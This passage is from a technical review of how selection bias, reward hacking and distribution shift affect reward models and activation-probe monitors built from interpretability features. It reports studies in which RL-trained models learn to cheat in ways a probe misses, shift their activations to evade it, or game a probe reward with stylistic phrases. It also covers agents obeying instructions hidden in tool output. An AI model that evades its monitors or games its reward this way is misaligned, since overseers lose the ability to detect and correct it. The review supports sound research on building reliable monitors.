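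These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical reward model. Many of the feature labels concern grammatical number, so the features were unusually alike. More than half of the repeated labels also appeared in several layers or parts of a network, whereas most screens use one layer. But a preference screen also selects similar features, since they all have to correlate with the same preference labels. If a reward model contains five features called "polite tone", an auditor who deletes one may wrongly conclude that politeness no longer affects the score.

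The usual scores for descriptions cannot detect this, because they measure only whether a description predicts when its own feature fires. McCann proposes a stricter test that uses texts on which one feature fires and a similar one does not. A good description should let a judge tell the two features apart on these texts. The description "plural nouns" would do no better than chance if both features respond to plural nouns. McCann has not yet tried this test on machine-written descriptions.

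The scores are also unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions of about 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means the features keep the same scores, and values around 0 mean the scores are noise. For the simulation score, a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token, while for the detection score it only picks out the texts where the feature fires.

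| What changed | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Average scores stayed fairly stable, but under both scores, the ten best-described features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Reporting only averages hides this instability. Some of the variation between sources may be genuine, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain the variation between draws from the same source.

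Selecting features by the quality of their descriptions is therefore a second screen, with its own winner's curse. With a reliability of 0.18, a feature that scores 0.20 above average in one draw should score only about 0.04 above average in the next. Averaging each description's score over several independent draws would reduce the noise.

### Which control detects which error

Suppose three features each have a measured correlation of 0.09 with preference in 1,000 pairs. The first is a null feature, and the second tracks length. The third tracks a quality that judges like, but the feature has no influence on what the model writes. On 10,000 new pairs, the first feature's correlation would probably fall to within 0.02 of zero. The other two correlations could both persist, and telling those features apart requires other controls.

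| Explanation for the correlation | Control | Result if the explanation is right | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Re-measure on new pairs, or repeat the whole screen with shuffled labels | The correlation disappears, or the shuffled screens look just as good | Confounds |
| Confound | Predict the label from the suspected property alone, and compare pairs matched on it | The property predicts about as well, and the feature adds nothing in matched pairs | Properties nobody thought to measure |
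| Information already in the text | Repeat the screen on networks with random weights | Their features predict about as well | Whether judges care about the property |
| No causal effect | Change the feature and measure the output on new prompts | The output barely changes | Features that can replace one another |

A researcher can shuffle the preference labels by reversing each pair's label with probability one half, treating repeated labels for the same pair as a unit, and then rerun every step of the screen. Shuffling preserves the overlap between features and the rarity of each one, both of which the formulas for independent features ignore. In the running example, the top 256 features would average about 0.087 in every shuffle, varying by about 0.001 between shuffles.

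This comparison can miss weak signals. If 100 of the 16,384 features had a true correlation of 0.05, the real screen would average about 0.088, barely more than the shuffled screens. A screen that looks no better than its shuffled versions may therefore still contain real features, but the researcher has no good way to tell which they are.

Passing an intervention test doesn't rule out a confound either. Strengthening a feature that tracks length may well make a model write longer answers. That would show that the feature influences the model, but not that judges preferred the original answers because they were long.

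## Optimisation experiments: screened features used as the reward

Using screened features as a reward involves two rounds of selection. The screen keeps the features that score highest on the labels, and optimisation then favours the outputs that score highest on those features. The simplest way to optimise against the reward is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to write responses that score highly. The screen's chance errors are then fixed parts of the reward, so both methods tend to favour outputs that the reward scores too highly.

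### How much best-of-N sampling gains

Let $u$ be the true quality of a response and $s$ its score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across responses to the same prompt. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, which is the reward's validity. If both are normally distributed, a response with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb E[u \mid s] = \rho\, s$$

The top scorer's average score is $e_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Its average true quality is therefore

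$$\text{true gain} = \rho\, e_N$$

With 16 samples, $e_N$ is 1.77. A builder who believes the validity is 0.6 will expect responses to improve by 1.06 standard deviations. If the screen inflated the validity and its real value is 0.3, responses will improve by only 0.53. The reward rises by 1.77 either way, so the builder can't tell the two cases apart by watching it.

| Samples | Rise in the reward | True gain if validity is 0.6 | True gain if validity is 0.3 |
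|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 512 | 3.04 | 1.83 | 0.91 |

Making up for low validity takes many more samples. A reward with a validity of 0.3 needs almost 3,000 samples to reach the predicted 1.06, while one with a validity of 0.6 needs only about three to reach 0.53.

Builders usually report accuracy on pairs instead of a correlation. Under the same assumptions, and if the labels always reflect true quality, a validity of $\rho$ gives an accuracy of $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. A validity of 0.6 gives about 70% and 0.3 gives about 60%, so overstating accuracy by ten points can double the promised gain.

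If errors are normally distributed, an inflated validity estimate only means that the actual gain is smaller than predicted. Even a reward made entirely of null features does no harm, because using it is equivalent to picking a response at random.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described this disappointment in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. It is the winner's curse applied to decisions instead of features, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) classifies it as a form of regression to the mean.

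Smith and Winkler's remedy, like the empirical Bayes method, shrinks the estimates, and shrinks unreliable ones more. In best-of-$N$ sampling, shrinking every score by the same factor corrects the estimated gain but doesn't change which response is chosen. The choice can change only if some scores are less reliable than others.

Good held-out accuracy does not remove the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied a method in which researchers fit a model to past data, choose the decisions with the best predicted outcomes, and then use a model to estimate how much those decisions help. They found that 53 of 55 relevant papers in *Management Science* used this method. They then simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The method still gave estimated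 employment gains of about 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies.

They also show that the error can persist when the model is accurate on held-out data and the researcher evaluates the decisions with a second model trained on separate data. Both models can share small biases that matter little in typical cases but a lot in the unusual ones an optimizer selects. The published gains may still be real, and the developers of one refugee-matching algorithm have since established gains with a method that does not rely on predicted outcomes.

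The equivalent mistake with a reward model would be to grade the outputs it selected using a second reward model trained on fresh preference pairs. This would expose null features, but both models could still favour long answers. A safer check is to ask judges to compare the selected outputs with ordinary ones.

### When more selection makes outputs worse

Drawing more samples can lower quality. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed this in 2023 using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised against them with best-of-$N$ sampling and reinforcement learning. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models were barely better than chance.

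Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern on problems with known answers. They sampled up to 512 solutions from a small Llama model and used a public reward model to pick one. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. This network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. Like Smith and Winkler's remedy, this lowers the least reliable scores.

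| How the response was chosen | School maths, best $N$ | School maths, $N=512$ | BIG-Bench Hard, best $N$ | BIG-Bench Hard, $N=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Most typical response | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Choosing the best $N$ after seeing the results inflates the peaks slightly, but that cannot explain a fall from 17% to 2%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, the best method was to ignore the reward model and take the most typical response.

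Normally distributed errors cannot produce such a decline, but rare large errors can. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains something that gets it the highest possible score regardless of quality, and the reward otherwise has a validity of 0.3. The true gain is 0.52 with 16 samples and peaks at about 0.68 with around 130. It then falls to 0.55 with 512 samples and 0.02 with 4,096, because larger sets are more likely to contain one of these responses, which are no better than average. At 4,096 samples, nearly every set contains at least one. An accuracy test would probably miss the problem, since only about four of 2,000 held-out pairs would include such a response.

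*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a general bound with the same tradeoff. As $N$ grows, the samples are more likely to include a good output, but the selected output is also more likely to be one on which the learned and true rewards disagree.

Mathematicians call the tail of a distribution heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

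$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t>0$$

If a reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and only the error is heavy-tailed, then an extremely high reward is almost certainly due to error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the standard safeguard in reinforcement learning fails in this case. The safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original's. A model can avoid most of the penalty by producing outputs with extremely high rewards only very rarely, and still earn an enormous average reward without being more useful. The paper also found that the errors of existing reward models looked light-tailed, so this failure may not occur with ordinary reward models.

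A reward built from SAE features could be more vulnerable to this kind of outlier, because SAE activations have no upper limit and a rare feature with a large weight can produce one.

Training can also push features outside the range seen in the screen, because it can change what the model writes, while best-of-$N$ sampling can only pick from responses the model already writes. The earlier screen kept 19 real features and 237 null ones with equal weights. If training raised all of them by the same amount, 93% of the increase in reward would come from null features. Raising null features wouldn't affect judges' preferences within the usual range, but it might beyond that range. For example, a feature that tracks bullet points might be unrelated to preference when responses contain up to five of them, but judges might still dislike a response with fifty.

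### Reward accuracy and the trained model

Training a language model can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses that the language model is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores, called the reward variance.

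Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against six others. One of the six ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them nearly equal scores, and training against it improved the true reward more slowly than training against less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Razin and colleagues point out that the negative correlation is not a general rule, since there were only six reward models and one was designed to be accurate and ineffective.

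The results also show why builders should measure a reward model's accuracy on responses from the model it is used to train. A reward model trained only on other models' responses was 76% accurate on such responses but 59% accurate on Pythia's. One trained only on Pythia's responses was 63% accurate on other models' responses and 66% accurate on Pythia's.

Null features also increase the variance of the scores, which complicates the advice to increase variance. In another experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest increase in its own reward. Because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not increase as much. Best-of-$N$ sampling uses only the ranking of the scores, so variance matters less and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

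Benchmark scores also predict training results only loosely. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark on which SARM scored 73.6, includes training experiments. Six reward models well matched to the language model being trained had benchmark scores from 60 to 69, but the resulting trained models differed by less than a point. Reward models built from a different language model, or trained on other kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-$N$ sampling but worse when used to train a model. SARM's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would train a model.

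*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with how well those models worked in use. The rank correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-$N$ sampling and from 0.03 to 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These figures are consistent with rankings of just six reward models, too few to show a difference between the benchmarks.

### Training against factuality probes

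Prasad and colleagues have run the most detailed test of internal features as a training reward. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), teaches Gemma-3-12B to deal with its own false claims:

1. Gemma writes detailed answers to about 20,000 factual prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts about 5 million claims from them and checks each one twice with a web search.
2. The researchers train one probe to locate claims and another to flag the false ones.
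3. Gemma responds to each false claim by keeping, retracting or correcting it. Gemini grades the retractions and corrections, and two further probes learn to predict the grades.
4. During reinforcement learning, the first two probes flag claims in new answers. The model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the other two probes supply the reward.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. They are attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

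The researchers fitted these probes to about 489,000 graded corrections and 138,000 graded retractions, rather than taking them from a preference screen, and chose between them mainly by AUC on separate prompts. The false-claim probe reached an AUC of 0.94 and each reward probe reached 0.88. With so many labels and so few candidates, selection is very unlikely to have inflated these figures. RLFR therefore tests the second round of selection, starting from a reward of known quality.

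The probe score is only part of the reward. The original Gemma also judges whether a response is readable and specific, and gives it little or no reward if it isn't. An adjustable penalty keeps retractions, which are easier than corrections, at about 40%. Early in training, the model still favoured retractions. By step 60 it was properly retracting half of the flagged false claims, up from 13%, while the share it corrected had fallen from 4% to 3%. By step 360 it corrected 17% and retracted 36%.

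The headline result is 58% fewer false claims, counting those that the model fixed or retracted. Much of this depends on running the probes alongside the model:

| Setup | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Original model, with probes flagging claims and its responses inserted into the answer | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Trained model with probes, responses not inserted | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, responses inserted | 57% |
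| The same, choosing the best of 32 responses | 58% |

Inserting the responses helps because the model then makes fewer false claims in the rest of its answer. The training had few visible side effects. Without the inserted responses, the model made as many claims as before, and Gemini preferred its answers 51% of the time. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

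### Did the probes stay accurate?

Prasad and colleagues checked the monitoring probes on the trained model's own activations. Without inserted responses, the probes caught 61% of false claims, compared with 62% before training, and 88% of their flags were correct. With inserted responses, the share caught fell from 62% to 56%. The remaining false claims may have been harder to detect, so the drop isn't necessarily a sign of evasion. The reward did not include these two probes' scores, so the model had no direct incentive to fool them.

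The researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 responses, running the probes on either the frozen copy or the trained model. The chosen responses fixed 22.7% of flagged false claims and retracted 32.7% with the frozen copy, compared with 22.9% and 32.4% with the trained model. Training had therefore not disturbed the activations that these probes use. But a response that wrongly gets a high score from the probes on one model could also get one on the other, so this doesn't show that the probes' scores still match Gemini's grades. The researchers don't report the reward probes' AUC on the trained model's responses, which would show whether they do.

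Their best-of-$N$ results give some indirect evidence. For the original model, the share of flagged claims that it fixed or retracted rose from 17% with one sample to 29% with 16 samples and 34% with 256. The gain over one sample, divided by $e_N$, stays between 6.1 and 6.6 percentage points for every $N$ from 4 to 256, as the formula for normal errors predicts, although the procedure also included a majority vote on whether to correct or retract. The results show no sign of the decline that Yu and colleagues saw.

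Choosing the best of 32 responses raised the share from 17% to 31% before training, but only from 52% to 55% afterwards. The trained model's responses may have become more alike, or training may already have achieved most of the improvement the probes can detect. In either case, further use of these probes as a reward would gain little.

The trained model also almost never kept a true claim that the probes had wrongly flagged, whereas the original model kept 29–44% of them. This is because the reward gave nothing for keeping a claim, and the researchers had trained the reward probes only on responses to false claims. The problem affects about one true claim per answer, out of more than 60 claims in total, and the 58% figure already subtracts these errors.

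Gemini graded the results with the same prompts that had produced the training labels, so the model could have learned to produce outputs that Gemini wrongly grades as good. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

### One probe as a selector and as a reward

A student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), produced the opposite result with a much smaller model, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen. The task was a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, and a program can check every answer exactly. The project's probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUC of 0.98.

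Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. When the same probe was then the only reward in training, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, from an earlier checkpoint, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

The probe had learned a confound, since correct answers in its training data tended to come with tidy reasoning, marked by phrases such as "let me analyze this step by step". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such stylistic markers. Before the optimisation runs, 15% of responses had at least three of them, and the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, all responses had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. The 0.98 was a fair estimate for the model's original responses, but the trained model no longer wrote responses like those.

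They also report that pushing activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy after training but not before. The evidence is weak because the difference from a random direction was 8 percentage points on about 97 puzzles, with a standard error of about 6 points.

Multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's score prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then receive at most a tenth of the full reward. Accuracy on the first answer in each response was 2.8 points higher than in ordinary training, but the difference was not significant when counting one response per puzzle. Most settings where builders want an internal reward have no exact checker.

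### SAE features as a reward for a robot

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, is the closest test of SAE features themselves. The researchers trained SAEs on Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm by producing short sequences of actions. Some features tracked the task or its current phase, and a small pilot linked some to success. In a simulator, the researchers sampled several action sequences at a time and ran the one with the highest feature-based reward.

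This selection raised the internal reward well above that of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. It also succeeded in one of four when sequences were chosen at random or with random features. It succeeded in all four with the model's normal procedure, and in three with the researchers' own sampler without reranking.

Four episodes give little information about success rates. One success in four is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 81%. If the SAE features had doubled the success rate from 25% to 50%, the chance of seeing at most one success would still be 31%. Detecting such a doubling reliably would take about 58 episodes for each method. Even the gap between one success and four is not significant ($p = 0.14$).

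The comparison with the normal procedure may also be unfair. If the researchers picked these four episodes because the normal procedure succeeded in them, no alternative could have beaten it. The two random controls did as badly as the SAE features, so switching between sampled sequences may itself have disrupted the robot. The study establishes that the internal reward rose substantially without any visible benefit, but not whether these features are useless as a reward or only weakly useful.

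### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some people think nobody should train models on interpretability signals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called doing so "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. They argue that a probe works as a monitor because training has not pushed the model to evade it. If training penalises whatever the probe detects, the model may learn to do the same thing in a form the probe misses, which would leave developers with a misbehaving model and no working monitor.

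Prasad and colleagues reply that their design removes the opportunity, because the probes read a frozen copy of the model. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by altering its own activations. They argue that changing behaviour proved easier than changing representations, and point out that the probes still worked on the trained model. They also see a large benefit in using probes to supply a reward where checking every output would cost too much. Using Gemini as the reward for 300 steps would have cost at least \$344,000, compared with about \$3,800 for the probes. They describe the result as "only a first data point".

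Freezing the copy of the model that the probe reads does seem to matter. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks with loopholes and lowered its reward whenever a probe on its own activations flagged cheating. The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe detected less. The researchers applied the penalty only through the reward and did not optimise the model directly against the probe's output. A frozen copy would block the shift in activations but not the earlier change in how the model cheated, which needs only different text. The stylistic tricks in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment also needed only different text. Their probe read a copy that they refreshed from the trained model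 every round, so they did not test a permanently frozen one.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping some of the correct labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges that were at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random flips. Null features enter a reward by chance, but they cause consistent mistakes because they inflate the scores of the same kinds of text every time.

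Developers can reduce the risk to monitoring by using different probes for the reward and the monitor, as RLFR does. The protection in RLFR is only partial because all four probes learned from the same model's activations and the same grader, and may share blind spots.

They can also grade a sample of outputs at regular intervals during training and compare the grades with the probe's scores. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's first run, the average probe score was 3 points above the true accuracy at step 30 and 16 points above it at step 40. Grading 1,000 outputs measures accuracy with a standard error of at most 1.6 points, which would have been precise enough to detect the gap when accuracy was still 53%.

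## Field evidence: how feature-based monitors perform on new data

A monitor flags a text when its score passes a threshold. Builders usually set the threshold to keep the false alarm rate, the share of harmless texts flagged, acceptably low. If they set it using the same texts they used to screen the features, false alarms will rise and detection will fall once the monitor is in use.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 texts, half of them harmful, and keeps the best 256 of 16,384 null features, as in the running example. On these texts, the equal-weight score averages 1.39 standard deviations above zero for harmful texts and 1.39 below zero for harmless ones. A threshold at 0.94 flags 1% of the harmless texts and about two thirds of the harmful ones. Because no feature is related to harm, both groups average zero on new texts, and the same threshold flags 17% of each.

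The builder can correct the false alarm rate by resetting the threshold using new harmless texts, which are usually easy to collect. The monitor would then flag 1% of harmless texts and also 1% of harmful ones, but the builder would need new harmful texts to measure the second rate.

### When harmful texts are rare

Small changes in the false alarm rate matter a great deal when there is little to find. If a share $\pi$ of texts is harmful, and the monitor has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are true is

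$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful. The builder measured 95% detection at 1% false alarms, but in use the monitor achieves 70% at 3%. For every million messages:

| | As measured | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful messages caught | 95 | 70 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 29,997 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 0.2% |

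A reviewer who expected to read about 106 alarms for each harmful message found will have to read 430. Most of that increase comes from the rise in false alarms. The fall in detection alone would raise the number only to 144, but it also lets 30 harmful messages through instead of 5.

For half of the alarms to be true at 70% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.007%. Even checking such a low rate takes a lot of data. Suppose the builder sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. The threshold is too low if all $m$ happen to fall below the score that a share $\alpha$ of harmless cases exceed, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping that probability to 5% requires

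$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Guaranteeing a 5% false alarm rate requires at least 59 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, a 1% rate requires 299, and a 0.007% rate requires about 43,000. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applied this requirement to monitors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. One test had only 23 such cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% rate, so Gao set no threshold despite an AUC of 0.87.

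AUC is a poor guide here because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In another of Gao's tests, a probe for detecting when an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output had an AUC of 0.92. But at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once, so its true detection rate is probably below 9%. On two other tests, monitors that combined activations with visible information had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 and detection rates of 64% and 72% at the same setting.

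Part of the difficulty is that the agent made ten attempts at each task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that task. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, about 40% of tasks will have at least one. A builder who sets the threshold on single attempts will get far more interruptions than expected. False alarms accumulate in the same way when a monitor checks every sentence of a long conversation.

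### New samples and new kinds of text

Gao's thresholds were meant to produce 10% false alarms but produced 19% to 20% on the test cases. The thresholds already allowed for the small calibration sample, so the more likely cause is distribution shift, meaning that the test cases differed in kind from the ones used to set the thresholds. Distribution shift can ruin a monitor even if its builder made no statistical mistake, and the remedies for selection bias don't correct it.

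A builder can separate the effects of selection bias and overfitting from those of distribution shift by measuring the monitor's performance on the data used to build it, on a new sample from the same source, and on data from another source. Selection bias and overfitting cause the drop from the first measurement to the second, and distribution shift causes any further drop.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a probe with a threshold set so that it would fire on 10% of positions in text from the Pile, a large public collection of writing. The probe fired at the intended rate on new text from the Pile, but at 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on a set of chatbot instructions. The error came from the change of text, and selection bias was negligible.

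The model can also change while the text stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed while developers' ordinary updates changed the underlying model. False alarm rates shifted but AUC barely changed, so a check based on AUC missed most of the failures. Resetting the threshold using trusted harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target.

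The harmless prompts used to set a monitor's threshold need to resemble real use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated prompts may give a very different false alarm rate on messages from real users. Statistical guarantees don't remove this problem, because they assume that calibration data and new data come from the same source. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) used a method that sets a threshold for a robot's failure alarm only when the data can support the promised error rates. On unfamiliar tasks, the promised rates held more often than with two competing methods, but the guarantee no longer applied.

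### SAE features against ordinary probes

Researchers had some reason to hope that SAE features would handle distribution shift well, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as spotting spam and judging whether a headline made the front page.

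They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best, and dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features. For each task, they used up to 1,024 training examples to pick the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then fitted a logistic regression to these features and compared it with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations.

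For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation AUC and measured it on test data, first with only the ordinary classifiers available and then with the SAE probes added. The SAE probes had the best validation AUC in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower test AUC only if the method with the best validation score sometimes does worse on test data than the one it replaces, so this is a small case of overfitting in model selection. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they used test AUC to choose the dictionaries and the number of features, but that would have helped the SAE probes, so it cannot explain the lower average.

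A weak baseline could have led to the opposite conclusion. When both methods used only the final token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes used the whole text, but fell to 8.7% when both did.

SAE probes also tended to lose on eight tasks with altered test data. In one task, a selected feature detected the phrase "living room" in new English text with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature responded to the English phrase and not the French one. Selection bias did not contribute to this drop, since the 0.99 was already measured on held-out data.

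Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing features that looked irrelevant. They had a language model rank eight selected features by their descriptions, and kept only the most relevant. This raised AUC on the altered data by 0.02 and 0.05 in two of three tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that most of the loss came from relevant features that failed on the new text, not from irrelevant ones.

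Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found the same pattern in a task closer to real monitoring. They used 4,046 examples to train probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with unfamiliar ways of disguising a request. Probes using at least five SAE features were nearly perfect on data like the training set but lost accuracy on the new data. An ordinary linear probe did well on both. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

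The SAE features did help the team find flaws in the data. Harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, and the team removed these differences before comparing the probes. This may have helped the ordinary probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could expose similar flaws.

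The interpretability researcher Sam Marks questioned what such experiments show about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because a rule that uses few concepts won't necessarily transfer well. He thinks a fairer test is to let people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. The language model's ranking in Kantamneni and colleagues' study was a limited version of this. Still, for someone building a monitor, picking the features with the largest differences has no clear advantage over using an ordinary probe.

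### From synthetic training data to real conversations

Many monitors must work on data unlike anything their builders can label in advance. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and social media posts about mental health.

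They chose one of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation on the synthetic data, and chose among six types of probe using development samples from four of the outside datasets. The probe they chose, an attention probe like those of Prasad and colleagues, had an average AUC above 0.95 on the development samples and about 0.92 on the test sets, where another type did slightly better.

The drop from 0.95 to 0.92 probably has little to do with choosing the best of six probes. The test average also includes two datasets that had no development samples, and the probe did poorly on one of them, the mental health posts. A fair estimate of selection bias would compare development and test results on only the four datasets common to both.

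The probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, while the best language model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to act alone where false alarms would affect users. The probe may do worse on real traffic, because they had GPT-4o rate each conversation from 1 to 10 and removed those with middling scores, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

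The figure also doesn't show how the probe would perform with a threshold carried over from other data. Among conversations given the same score, the share that were truly high-stakes varied by dataset and was usually higher than the score implied. A single threshold would therefore give different error rates in each setting. A few labeled examples from the intended setting can help, since training on as few as 32 improved the probe.

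### Probes for Gemini and Claude

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the most detailed account of distribution shift in a commercial system. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each threshold to minimise a weighted error on validation data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. They deliberately made the test data different from the validation data. For example, the ordinary prompts were about coding in the test set and other subjects in the validation set.

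| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the text | 14% | 99% | 63% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Attention weights, but maximum over tokens | 8% | 0% | 3% | 1.9% | 44% |
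| Their selected design | 9% | 3% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. Averaging scores over so much text dilutes a short harmful request until the score falls below the threshold. If the maximum is used instead, harmless text can score above the threshold, because every extra token is another chance for a high score, just as extra attempts were in Gao's test. The selected design averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. It handled long texts nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train.

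Choosing among training runs helped much less than changing the design. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. This lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.008 compared with the median run, while changing the design lowered the error from 0.064 to 0.025. The chosen run often did much worse on the test data than the best run, which suggests that validation error was not a reliable way to distinguish between runs.

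No design handled every kind of shift. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories and raised false alarms on 7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to a full language model. Doing this for about 8% of prompts gave lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

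Anthropic's system for Claude also combines the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that checks every conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. The probe reads all of the model's layers, so nobody has to choose one, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 attempts to extract harmful information, from people whose attempts were never used for training. This split also guards against a probe that only recognises particular people's writing.

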